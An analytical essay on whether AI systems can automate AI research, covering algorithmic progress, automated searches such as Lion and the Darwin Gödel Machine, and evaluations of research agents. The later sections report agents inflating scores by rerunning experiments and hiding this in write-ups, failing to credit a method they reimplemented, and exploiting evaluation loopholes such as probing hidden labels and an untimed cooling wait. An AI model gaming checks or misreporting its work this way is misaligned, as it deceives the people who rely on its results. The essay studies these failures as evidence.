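This would matter less if training on checkable tasks also made models much better at everything else. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes such generalisation as still fairly limited. There is plenty of data on coding but much less that demonstrates good research taste. Companies might therefore have to train models on each part of AI research separately, by recording researchers' screens or building a practice environment for each kind of task.

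Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build environments to teach AI models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He finds it odd that some people are enthusiastic about this approach and also expect human-like AI soon, since a system that learned the way people do wouldn't need these environments. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, adds that it isn't clear models have become much better at learning from limited data; developers may mostly have given them broader and better data.

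The other suspected gap is learning after training, which is also Byrnes's main reason for expecting a new paradigm. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* describes a limited test of this called EBR-bench, in which a model repeatedly plays a long, campaign-style board game. Models play reasonably well from the start, but so far they have improved little, if at all, with practice. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and predicted another age of research from 2026.

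Forethought replies that an AI company has a big advantage when the task is AI research, because it can watch its own systems fail at the real job. It can then work with human experts to build demonstrations, tests and practice tasks for each weakness. This would be slow and expensive, but it wouldn't require a new learning method.

For the rest of the economy, Forethought relies on AI inventing a much more data-efficient learning algorithm. It argues that such an algorithm would work outside the data centre because learning algorithms generalise far better than trained networks. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm could learn either game. This seems right, but it concedes much of the case for new methods, because engineering would sustain the loop only at first and going further would require an invention.

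Inventing new methods would have a drawback, which Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models are good at working with the Transformer because they trained on millions of tutorials, discussions and programs about it. A technique that an AI had just invented would have no such material, so the next model might be worse than a human researcher at using it. Developers could generate examples, but that would take time and compute. Forethought expects the tax to slow progress but not to stop it from accelerating.

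### Where past efficiency gains came from

Clark's description of progress is partly a historical claim that can be checked against some evidence. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

The researchers began by removing individual improvements from a small Transformer, such as better update rules and better ways to represent word order, and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The researchers also compared the full modern design with an LSTM, a network that reads text one piece at a time and was standard for language before the Transformer. All the changes together reduced the compute needed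 by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate reductions would have predicted 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

That left most of the 22,000 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each:

L − 1.9 = a × C^(−α)

Here L is the model's prediction error, 1.9 is an estimate of the error that no model can avoid, C is training compute, and a and α are constants for each design. The Transformer has the larger α, so its error falls faster as compute grows, and its lead over the LSTM widens. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to bring the avoidable error down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5.

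A Transformer without the main refinements made since 2017 improved with scale at almost the same rate as a modern one, so those refinements save about the same proportion of compute at any scale.

The following breakdown comes from extending the curves to about 1.3 × 10²² calculations, which the trend among notable models had reached by 2023. The shares are on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply.

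| Source of the gain | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Moving from the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Dividing compute better between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All the other changes counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The second row comes from a correction to a popular rule for using extra compute. In 2020 researchers recommended using most of it for larger models, and in 2022 others found that the amount of data should grow as fast as model size. The 3.7 figure is based on the assumption that developers followed each rule while it was current, but for many models nobody knows whether they did.

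The factor of 352 is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, whose largest network had only 29 million parameters. Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the gap. But the first two rows still account for most of the gain if the difference between the curves' exponents is 25% larger or smaller. The total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, which might come from better data or from many small changes that the study missed. The study stops in 2023, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models.

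### What the history implies

At first sight, this result weakens Clark's position, because an engineering loop that began in 2012 and never found the Transformer would have missed most of the gain. It also conflicts with Genewein and colleagues' view that efficiency gains come largely from many incremental changes.

But although the Transformer was a new architecture, developers trained it much as they had trained earlier networks, by having it predict text and adjusting its parameters to reduce the error. So the study is good evidence that rare, large ideas matter, but much weaker evidence that AI needs a new way of learning. The rule for dividing compute is even less of a problem for Clark, because researchers found it by training many models and fitting curves to the results, which automated researchers should be able to do.

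The years after 2017 also look a lot like Clark's cycle. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that as compute budgets grew about fourfold a year, a Transformer's measured advantage over an LSTM would have grown about 63% a year even without further inventions. Developers got these gains by building larger models and fixing what broke.

The gains in algorithmic efficiency depended on more compute, which is a problem for anyone expecting an intelligence explosion. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for a training run of 10¹⁶ calculations, which is tiny by current standards, algorithms may have become only 20 times as efficient, compared with the 32-fold gain in hardware efficiency that a decade of Moore's law would bring. Forethought accepts that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant, and that this "could very plausibly block" a software intelligence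 explosion.

A shortage of compute would make major ideas less valuable and also harder to find, because their benefits may not show up in small experiments. A million automated researchers who could run only small experiments might test an idea as important as the Transformer and discard it.

Improvements in data offer more support for Clark's view. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that combined public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At 10¹⁹ calculations, the newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newer designs by a factor of only 3.7. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt observed that automated researchers could make many such improvements by changing the data and testing the resulting model.

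It is unclear how long that would last. Most of the collections are different selections from the same web crawl, and filtering can improve a fixed stock of text only to a limited extent. Small models also benefit an unusual amount from careful filtering. All the designs were Transformers, so the experiment doesn't contradict the finding that the Transformer mattered most.

### Which parts of the work AI does now

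How far engineering can go also depends on how much of AI research is engineering. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the work of a frontier company into more than sixty tasks, modelled on a database that economists use to study automation. The tasks fall into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Epoch AI rates how far current AI automates each task:

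- **0:** AI adds nothing.
- **1:** AI is occasionally convenient.
- **2:** AI speeds up parts of the task, while a person drives.
- **3:** AI does large chunks under close direction.
- **4:** AI completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises.
- **5:** AI does the task with little or no human involvement.

The ratings are subjective, but OpenAI has used the same six phases to classify what its research agents write. OpenAI's findings can be compared with forecasts from two years earlier, when Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their work for *Automation of AI R&D*.

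| Work | Judgement in the 2024 interviews | OpenAI's agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting research directions | Harder to automate | Still a minimal share of what they write |
| Writing code for experiments | Easier | Part of the largest category in January, which has grown since |
| Debugging | Easier | One team has stopped holding help sessions for researchers |
| Monitoring training runs | Easier | Notable growth |
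| Interpreting results | Harder | Growth, as in every category |

The eight interviewees all expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on coding and debugging. So far they have been broadly right about which tasks would be automated first, but most were too cautious about the speed. The two most optimistic thought agents would write code and run experiments from a plain description within five years. Two years after the interviews, OpenAI reported a system that does well-defined research tasks lasting a few days. One of the more sceptical interviewees called a 20–50% productivity gain an extremely optimistic upper bound, but Kokotajlo now estimates that AI makes software engineers at leading companies about twice as fast.

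The small share for planning is weaker evidence than it looks, because a decision about what to research next may take one paragraph, while the code to test it takes thousands of lines. Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* reports that people also spend relatively little of a project on hypotheses and plans, even though these are vital. OpenAI's staff still choose the research goals, which is better evidence. On Epoch AI's scale, much of the coding would be at around 3 or 4 and the choice of direction considerably lower.

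Even if every task on the list scored a five, AI might not be able to run the whole process. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that large research projects contain a lot of "dark matter", work that fits no category on a list. AI might also be able to run the process without scoring a five on every task. Epoch AI notes that AI systems might not need to do some of the tasks people do, such as writing memos for colleagues, and might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research.

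### What would decide the point

Clark says he would change his mind if no AI system can train its own successor by the end of 2028. He would then conclude that the current paradigm has a fundamental deficiency and that people will have to invent a way past it. That would be a fair conclusion unless a chip shortage or new regulation had caused the delay. Success would be weaker evidence, because the system might only be following a procedure that people wrote.

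A better test would hold training compute fixed and let AI systems improve a model for several generations using only known methods. In the estimate that Gundlach and colleagues examined, efficiency rose almost threefold a year. If efficiency in the test kept rising at a similar rate, engineering alone could improve the systems a great deal. If the gains added up to less than a factor of ten and then stopped, further improvement would require new ideas. Gains should be measured against the best current model, because a comparison with an LSTM can show exponential progress even when nobody has improved on the Transformer.

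The test should also include long research projects that no program can grade, with human experts judging the results. If ordinary Transformers trained with familiar methods begin to improve with practice on tests like EBR-bench, engineering will have closed the gap in learning after training that Byrnes thinks only a new paradigm can close.

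## Learning algorithms already discovered by automated search

If familiar methods run out, automated search might find the next one. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) traces automated search for learning rules back to at least 1994, when a team that included Yoshua Bengio evolved a rule for a network of four neurons. Later searches have found rules that beat human-designed rules for the same job. These searches are the most direct evidence so far on whether a machine can invent a learning method.

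### A search with two loops

In the inner loop, a system learns a task with a candidate rule. In the outer loop, a program changes the rule according to how well the system learned. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, write the inner loop as

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + g(∇f(θₜ), φ)

Here θ stands for the parameters of the network that is learning and f for its error. The gradient, ∇f, shows how the error changes as each parameter changes. The learning rule is g, and φ is the set of numbers that defines it. Ordinary training never touches φ. The outer loop adds up the errors over T steps of learning, averages the total over many tasks, and adjusts φ to reduce it. In its simplest form, that is

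L(φ) = average over tasks of [f(θ₁) + f(θ₂) + … + f(θ_T)]

φₖ₊₁ = φₖ − β∇L(φₖ)

where β sets the size of each adjustment.

In a simple example, a task has one parameter, θ, which starts at 10, and the error is θ². The gradient is 2θ, and the candidate rule subtracts φ times the gradient. With φ = 0.1, two steps of learning bring θ to 8 and then 6.4. The errors are 64 and 40.96, which total about 105. A larger φ would reduce the total, so the outer loop raises it, say to 0.2. The inner loop starts again from 10, reaches 6 and then 3.6, and the total falls to about 49. The outer loop can't raise φ indefinitely, because at 1.2 every step overshoots and nearly doubles the error.

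This example only tunes a setting. To find a new algorithm, φ has to describe something that can take many forms, such as a neural network or a computer program. Programs usually have no useful gradient, so the outer loop often changes them at random and keeps the ones that work better.

### Learned optimisers and AutoML-Zero

Andrychowicz and colleagues used a small LSTM network as the update rule. For each parameter, it combined the latest gradient with a memory of earlier ones to compute how much to change the parameter. They trained it to train another small network to recognise handwritten digits, and it beat four standard hand-designed optimisers at this task. It also worked on networks with twice as many units or an extra layer. But it failed when they changed the function that each unit applies to its input, so the rule it had learned suited only a narrow class of networks.

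The outer loop used Adam, a hand-designed optimiser, so the learned optimiser was not used to make a better one. In 2021, however, Metz and colleagues used a learned optimiser in its own training, according to *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

AutoML-Zero searched for whole learning algorithms. Each candidate was a program with three parts, which set the initial values, made predictions, and learned from the correct answers. Programs could use 65 high-school-level mathematical operations, but no derivatives or machine learning concepts. The first programs were empty. In each cycle, the search picked a few programs at random, copied the best of them with a random change, and discarded the oldest program in the population.

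In one experiment, the programs had to imitate small neural networks with random weights. When there was only one network to imitate, evolution wrote its weights directly into the program. No fixed set of weights would work for many networks, and in that case evolution produced backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how much each weight contributed to an error. The result is less impressive because Real and colleagues had limited the programs to the operations and length of a known solution.

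A second experiment relaxed those limits and had programs learn to tell two kinds of small image apart. The best evolved algorithm was right 84.06% of the time, compared with 82.22% for a simple human-designed two-layer network. It used normalised gradients and a form of weight averaging, both of which researchers already knew. The search had no access to published papers, so it rediscovered these techniques independently. Independent rediscovery is much harder to establish for a language model. However, the programs could not express convolution, which was crucial to the best image models of the time.

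### Lion

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, wanted a rule that would work on large models, so they started their search from AdamW, a version of Adam that most developers used. The search built programs from 45 common mathematical functions. The starting point mattered because the best of 2 million random programs was still much worse than AdamW.

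Each candidate trained a small model in under 20 minutes on one chip, and the whole search took about 3,000 chip-days. The real training runs could be more than 10,000 times larger. Many candidates had adapted to quirks of the small tasks, so the researchers kept only the ones that also did well on progressively larger tasks. The winning program still contained useless steps, including an arcsine, which they removed. They called the result Lion. For a parameter w with gradient g, Lion keeps a running average m of past gradients and makes these updates:

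w ← w − η[sign(0.9m + 0.1g) + λw]

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

The step size is η, and λ sets a gentle pull towards zero. Because the sign function gives +1 or −1 for any non-zero number, every parameter moves by the same amount apart from that pull. If m is 0.5 and g is −2, then 0.9m + 0.1g is 0.25, so Lion lowers w, even though the latest gradient alone would have raised it.

Lion stores one running average for every parameter, while AdamW stores two. In one case, this reduced the number of chips needed to train an image model from 16 to 8. Lion also reduced the compute for pre-training on a large image collection by up to a factor of five. Its advantage was smaller on language. In models of up to 7.5 billion parameters trained on a very large body of text, Lion's prediction error matched an older optimiser's, although its models did slightly better on other tests. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026),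 a survey of optimisers, warns that rules discovered on small tasks need especially careful checks at other scales.

Lion resembles signSGD, an earlier hand-designed rule that also uses signs, but it tracks past gradients differently. It is a new algorithm within a known paradigm, by the standard that credits Watkins with Q-learning. Google has used Lion in its system for predicting clicks on search ads.

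### DiscoRL

Lion changes how a network reduces its error, but people still define the error. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the web page for their Nature paper, describes a search at Google DeepMind that went further.

Reinforcement learning agents usually learn with the help of predictions that people have chosen, such as the value of an action. In DiscoRL, agents also make extra predictions to which nobody has assigned a meaning. A second neural network, the meta-network, takes in the agent's predictions and rewards and defines the error that the agent should reduce. It starts with random parameters, so at first it is a random learning rule. One round of the search works like this:

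1. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, learns using the same meta-network.
2. The program measures how well the agents perform.
3. It calculates which small change to the meta-network would have improved their performance, and makes that change.

The researchers ran this search on 57 Atari games and used the resulting rule, Disco57, to train new agents on two collections of games that the search had not used, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those collections to the search, which produced a second rule, Disco103, and tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. DiscoRL beat or competed with the best existing methods on several challenging benchmarks. It also worked for agents with far more parameters than those in the search. A wider range of training environments produced a better rule, which suggests that the approach could improve further.

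An earlier paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, called it an open question whether a search could find alternatives to value functions and temporal-difference learning. DiscoRL partly answers it, because its search found useful things to predict that its designers had not specified. Some of its extra predictions anticipated large rewards, and others anticipated how unpredictable the agent's own future choices would be. But the agents still learned by trial from rewards that people had defined, so DiscoRL is a new algorithm for reinforcement learning rather than an alternative to it. It is also harder to understand than Lion, because the rule consists of a neural network's parameters instead of a few lines of mathematics.

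### AlphaEvolve and Gemini

AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, uses language models to propose changes to programs. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result. AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from a database, prompts Gemini models to improve them, runs the new versions, and stores the promising ones with their scores. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system's predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions of proposals from a language model, while AlphaEvolve can work with thousands.

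One of the routines AlphaEvolve sped up multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve found better ways to divide each multiplication into blocks that suit the chip, which made the routine 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The overall saving was smaller because the routine took up only part of the training time, an effect known as Amdahl's law. Making the routine 1.23 times as fast saves about 19% of its running time, so a 1% overall saving implies that it took up about 5% of training.

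At the rate Chan and colleagues assume training efficiency is improving today, a 1% gain equals about two days of progress. The reduction in human work may matter more. AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimise the routine from several months of engineering to days, although Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the original time as weeks.

This is a feedback loop, since AlphaEvolve works better with stronger language models and also makes such models cheaper to train. But Novikov and colleagues describe the gains as moderate and say that each improvement takes months to feed into the next version of AlphaEvolve. People also have to set up the problems. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

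The Gemini result only optimised a given measure, but AlphaEvolve can also change how a system learns. In work on matrix multiplication, it rewrote a training procedure in 15 steps, changing the optimiser, the starting values and the definition of the error. The new procedure found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes a more direct case, in which Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to find learning algorithms for games with hidden information. One of them, VAD-CFR, outperformed the best existing methods. It is a variant of regret minimisation, a known approach in which a player learns from how much better other moves would have done.

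### From the Gödel machine to the Darwin Gödel Machine

In all of these searches, people wrote the outer loop and it stayed the same. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, removes that restriction. It is a program that can rewrite any of its own code, including the part that looks for improvements. It makes a change only after proving that

E[utility | new code] > E[utility | current code]

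where utility is a measure of success that people give it, and E is the expected value. If the proof is valid and its assumptions are true, the machine never makes a change that it should expect to leave it worse off.

Requiring a proof also makes the design impractical. Zhang, Hu and colleagues give the example of adding a seemingly helpful testing tool to a coding agent. The tool's effect depends on how the underlying model was trained and what the agent is working on, and a tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another. Without restrictive assumptions, nobody can prove in advance that such a change will improve the agent.

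The Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes instead of proving that they will help. It starts with a simple coding agent, which runs on a fixed language model and has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the program picks an agent from its archive, favouring those that score well and have produced few offspring. The agent examines the record of its attempts at a coding benchmark, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The program then tests the new version and archives it if it can still edit code. Weak versions stay in the archive too, because they sometimes lead to better ones. Two ancestors of the best agent scored worse than their own parents.

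After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a test of real software problems, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. These improvements also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model the search had not used, raising the agent's score from 19.0% to 59.5%.

To test whether better agents were also better at making the next improvement, the researchers ran a second version in which the original agent wrote all the changes. This version improved early but soon levelled off, and it finished well behind the one in which the improved agents modified themselves. This is good evidence of recursion, though only on a small scale, and the experiment did not directly compare the first and last agents at improving the same code.

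The Darwin Gödel Machine found a better harness rather than a new way for a network to learn. The language model never changed, and the agents could not modify the archive or the way the program chose among them. A single run took about two weeks and was expensive, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues don't know whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer one. They suggest that later versions could rewrite the code that trains their own model, which would make it possible to find new learning methods.

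### Improving the improver

The experiment also assumed that better coding agents are better at improving themselves. That is plausible when self-improvement is a coding task, but an agent with a high score may still produce poor successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), addresses this with a measure based on an agent's clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. An agent that scores 40% but leads to versions that score 60% can then count as more promising than one that scores 50% and leads to no better versions.

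Another 2026 successor, Hyperagents, also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a paper on evolving learned optimisers from scratch, says this has led to gains across several domains. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, more of the improver Iₖ can change from round to round.

### Why search has not found a new paradigm

The table shows what people supplied to each of the main searches and whether the result made the next search better.

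| Search | What people supplied | What it found | Did the result help the next search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned optimiser, 2016 | Training tasks, the LSTM design and Adam | An update rule for a narrow class of networks | No |
| AutoML-Zero | 65 operations, labelled examples and a three-part program | Known techniques in a new combination | No |
| Lion | 45 functions, AdamW, test tasks and the final simplification | A new algorithm | No |
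| DiscoRL | Games, rewards and the design of the networks | A new algorithm | No |
| AlphaEvolve for Gemini | Working code and a scoring function | Faster code for the same calculation | Slightly, through cheaper training |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A fixed language model, coding benchmarks and the selection process | A better harness | Yes, within one run |

In every case, people defined the learning problem before the search began. AutoML-Zero is the clearest example because it otherwise gave the search so much freedom. Its evaluation code gives the correct label to the learning part of the program after each prediction, so every task is supervised learning. The search could not have discovered reinforcement learning, however long it ran, because no program ever had to choose an action and wait for a reward. DiscoRL's tasks include actions and rewards because people had already invented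 reinforcement learning.

A third loop could search for better ways to pose the problem, but it would need its own score, and someone would have to choose that too. A machine could still discover a paradigm, because a broad enough goal, such as doing well in a rich and unfamiliar world, might reward many ways of learning that nobody has thought of. Such a search would probably take a lot of computation, since good algorithms are already rare in much smaller search spaces.

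Language models might make automated search more efficient by judging whether an idea is promising before anyone writes a program to score it. AlphaEvolve can already use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to measure, such as how simple a program is. Novikov and colleagues have not optimised it for judging ideas, but they suggest that models could first give feedback on high-level ideas, with automatic tests following once there is code to run.

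## How well AI agents do original research on learning methods

In an automated search, people pose the problem and write the scoring function. An AI doing original research would also have to come up with an approach, interpret the experiments and drop ideas that aren't working. Epoch AI built InnovationEval to test whether agents can do this for learning methods. Each agent starts from a strong existing training method and tries to invent a better one. Epoch AI then compares the agent's improvement with the gain from a recent human invention the agent has never seen. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the agents fell far short of the human result.

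### The method the agents had to match

The human invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. It addresses a weakness of GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used to train R1. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit or blame, so when one wrong character makes a program fail, the correct tokens are penalized too.

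But a failed program often comes with an explanation, such as an error message reporting a division by zero on line 73. A language model that reads the message can often see what it did wrong. SDPO turns this ability into a training signal:

1. The model answers a question several times.
2. A program checks each answer and returns feedback, such as an error message. If another attempt succeeded, the program adds it as a sample solution.
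3. The same model rereads its original answer alongside the feedback and calculates how likely it would now be to write each token.
4. Training moves the model's original probabilities towards the revised ones.

Rereading is much faster than writing a new answer. It gives each token its own advantage:

A = log [P(token | question, feedback, answer so far) / P(token | question, answer so far)]

In one example, the model has to write a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." After the feedback, the model assigns about the same probability as before to most of its answer, but a much lower probability to the part with the mistake. If the probability of a token there falls from 0.6 to 0.1, its advantage is log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8, so training makes it less likely. A token whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5 has an advantage of about +0.9.

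Over a whole answer, SDPO minimises

L = Σₜ KL(studentₜ ‖ teacherₜ)

where studentₜ is the model's set of probabilities for the next token without the feedback, teacherₜ is the set with it, and KL measures how far apart they are. The algorithm holds the teacher fixed during each update. Otherwise the model could close the gap by learning to ignore the feedback.

On competitive programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. SDPO needed a quarter as many attempts to match GRPO's final accuracy. It also did better on average on science questions and tool use. The only feedback on those tasks was whether an answer was right, so SDPO used successful attempts to explain the failed ones.

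SDPO combines reinforcement learning with distillation, a known technique in which one model learns to imitate another. Like Lion, it is a new algorithm within a known paradigm, so an agent that matched it would have invented a learning method but not a new paradigm.

### What the agents produced

Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours and cut off their internet access. Hübotter and colleagues' runs on science questions took about six hours on four GPUs, so each model's budget would have covered roughly 125 runs of that size.

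By a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training significantly slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only changes within the scope of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying existing methods. Epoch AI puts Fable 5's share of SDPO's gain at 2%, and Owen and Bye concluded that its technique did not work.

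Both agents, Fable 5 and Sol, made their results look better than they were. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance. If scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will typically score about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method is useless. Transcripts show that both agents recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol left them out. Both agents also described their mechanisms at length, although these did little, and they barely acknowledged the earlier work the mechanisms were based on.

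METR (2026) had a similar problem when it tried to measure how long a software task Sol could complete, because its estimate depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating it detected. A company that used such agents for research would need people to check every result, which would take up much of the time the agents saved.

Epoch AI also tested newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO. Its description of the method didn't mention SDPO, though it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several experiments gave negative results. No model matched the original paper's score, even when Epoch AI supplied the paper's text.

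The 15% partly reflects poor execution, because models that had the idea still couldn't make it work as well as its inventors had.

InnovationEval tested only two agents against one human method that neither knew, so it can't measure how inventive AI is in general. Hübotter and colleagues' paper is also a demanding comparison because it describes an idea that worked, and most research ideas don't. Nobody gave human teams the same assignment and budget, so we don't know how many would have come up with something as good. Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may have put it at a further disadvantage. The evaluation does show that two leading models of mid-2026 could not reliably produce a useful new algorithm with a substantial budget, and that their own reports were a poor guide to whether they had succeeded.

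### Research questions without a score

The agents in InnovationEval had a metric to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that have no such metric. The researchers gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, then had authors of that paper grade the result as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent couldn't look up the answer because the paper was unpublished. The graders knew the question well, having spent months on it themselves.

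They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas of language models and how to control them. The other was about detecting changes in the kind of data given to a model that works with tables. Both questions required the agents to form hypotheses, design experiments and interpret the results, though neither was about inventing a learning method. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and a separate GPU budget.

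The graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, but thought the engineering was much better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU setups and ran hundreds of experiments without human help. Of the eleven collaborators who were asked about this beforehand and answered, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents also started with reasonable ideas, which resembled the graders' own early approaches. They went wrong by treating poor early results on small or artificial datasets as decisive and turning to something less ambitious. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours. It had 110 hours left, but instead of trying a new approach it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.

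Both agents got feedback from AI reviewers, which found many of the flaws that the graders later found. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on changing data with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness. Sol spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, but it also ran experiments that were too small and found nothing new.

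Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents started with claims that would have made their papers more appealing, but dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Perhaps they were more honest than the agents in InnovationEval because they had no simple score to inflate.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have favoured their own approaches. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they couldn't simply report that they had failed. Some of the core team, including the two who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and the team acknowledges that this could have influenced its choices. But bias is unlikely to explain the rejections, because most of the AI reviewers were also unimpressed and both papers broke the conference's page limit.

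Newer models might do better. Kirgis and colleagues compared the agents' failure to change course with results from EBR-bench, the long board game at which models had improved little with practice. Ou has since reported, in Epoch AI's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans on EBR-bench*, that three newer models (Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2) got much better at the game over ten playthroughs, which no earlier model had managed. This weakens the argument that learning from practice requires a new paradigm. It doesn't refute Byrnes, because models in the earlier tests learned by keeping written notes, and he doubts that a model can keep building on new concepts without changing its parameters.

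### Where agents have beaten people

Agents do much better when they can measure their progress and try again. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models propose changes to a training program, write the code, test it on GPUs and use the results to suggest further changes. Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic describe an *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a team of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents whose task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. People might one day face a similar problem in supervising AI systems smarter than themselves.

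In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. In another experiment, Fable 5 set a speed record for training a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images.

| Task | Agents' best result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training a small model for mathematics | 69.4% accuracy | 48.0% with standard GRPO; 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course |
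| Training a small text predictor to a fixed accuracy | 19.7 minutes | 35.9 minutes for the starting program; 2.1 minutes for the best human entry |
| Training a strong model with a weak teacher | 0.97 of the gap closed | 0.23 for two human researchers |
| Reducing ten alignment failures | Better than the human methods | Methods from 28 experienced researchers |
| Training an image classifier to 94% accuracy | 1.83 seconds | 1.98 seconds for the previous record |

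In the third row, a score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on the correct answers.

The agents often had an easier assignment than their human competitors. The two researchers in the third row spent seven days tuning four existing methods. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours over five days and could check their scores without limit. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours each to develop a method and couldn't revise it after seeing the results. The comparisons are therefore better evidence of the value of easy, repeated testing than of who has better ideas. Still, the agents did no better when they started from the human researchers' ideas, which suggests that they didn't need this help for problems like these.

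Most of the winning changes were fairly ordinary. The best post-training recipe in Si and colleagues' experiment was mainly a simplified GRPO. It removed the limits on how far each update could move the model, used a more basic form of reinforcement learning, and had carefully tuned settings. Fable 5 saved time on CIFAR-10 by starting with images shrunk to 24 pixels across and working up to the full 32. Contestants had long used this trick on larger images, but it was missing from the public CIFAR-10 records. In Prime Intellect's speedrun, too, the winning changes were adjustments to the optimiser, such as caps on update size.

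One of the more surprising weak-to-strong ideas, called Overlap Density, keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the structure of the strong model's internal representations. Wen and colleagues call it "alien", though they could understand how it worked.

In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), reviewers judged that only three of roughly 250 solutions by AI agents (1.2%) went clearly beyond established methods for the task. Those three reframed a particular task but did not introduce a new basic technique. Sixteen solutions (6.3%) exploited loopholes in the evaluation.

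Loopholes also inflated some of the successes. Wen and colleagues' agents worked out hidden labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Fable 5 appeared to make CIFAR-10 training 22.0% faster, but the speedup fell to 7.6% after people removed its tricks. One trick was to wait for 60 untimed seconds so that the chip could cool down and run faster.

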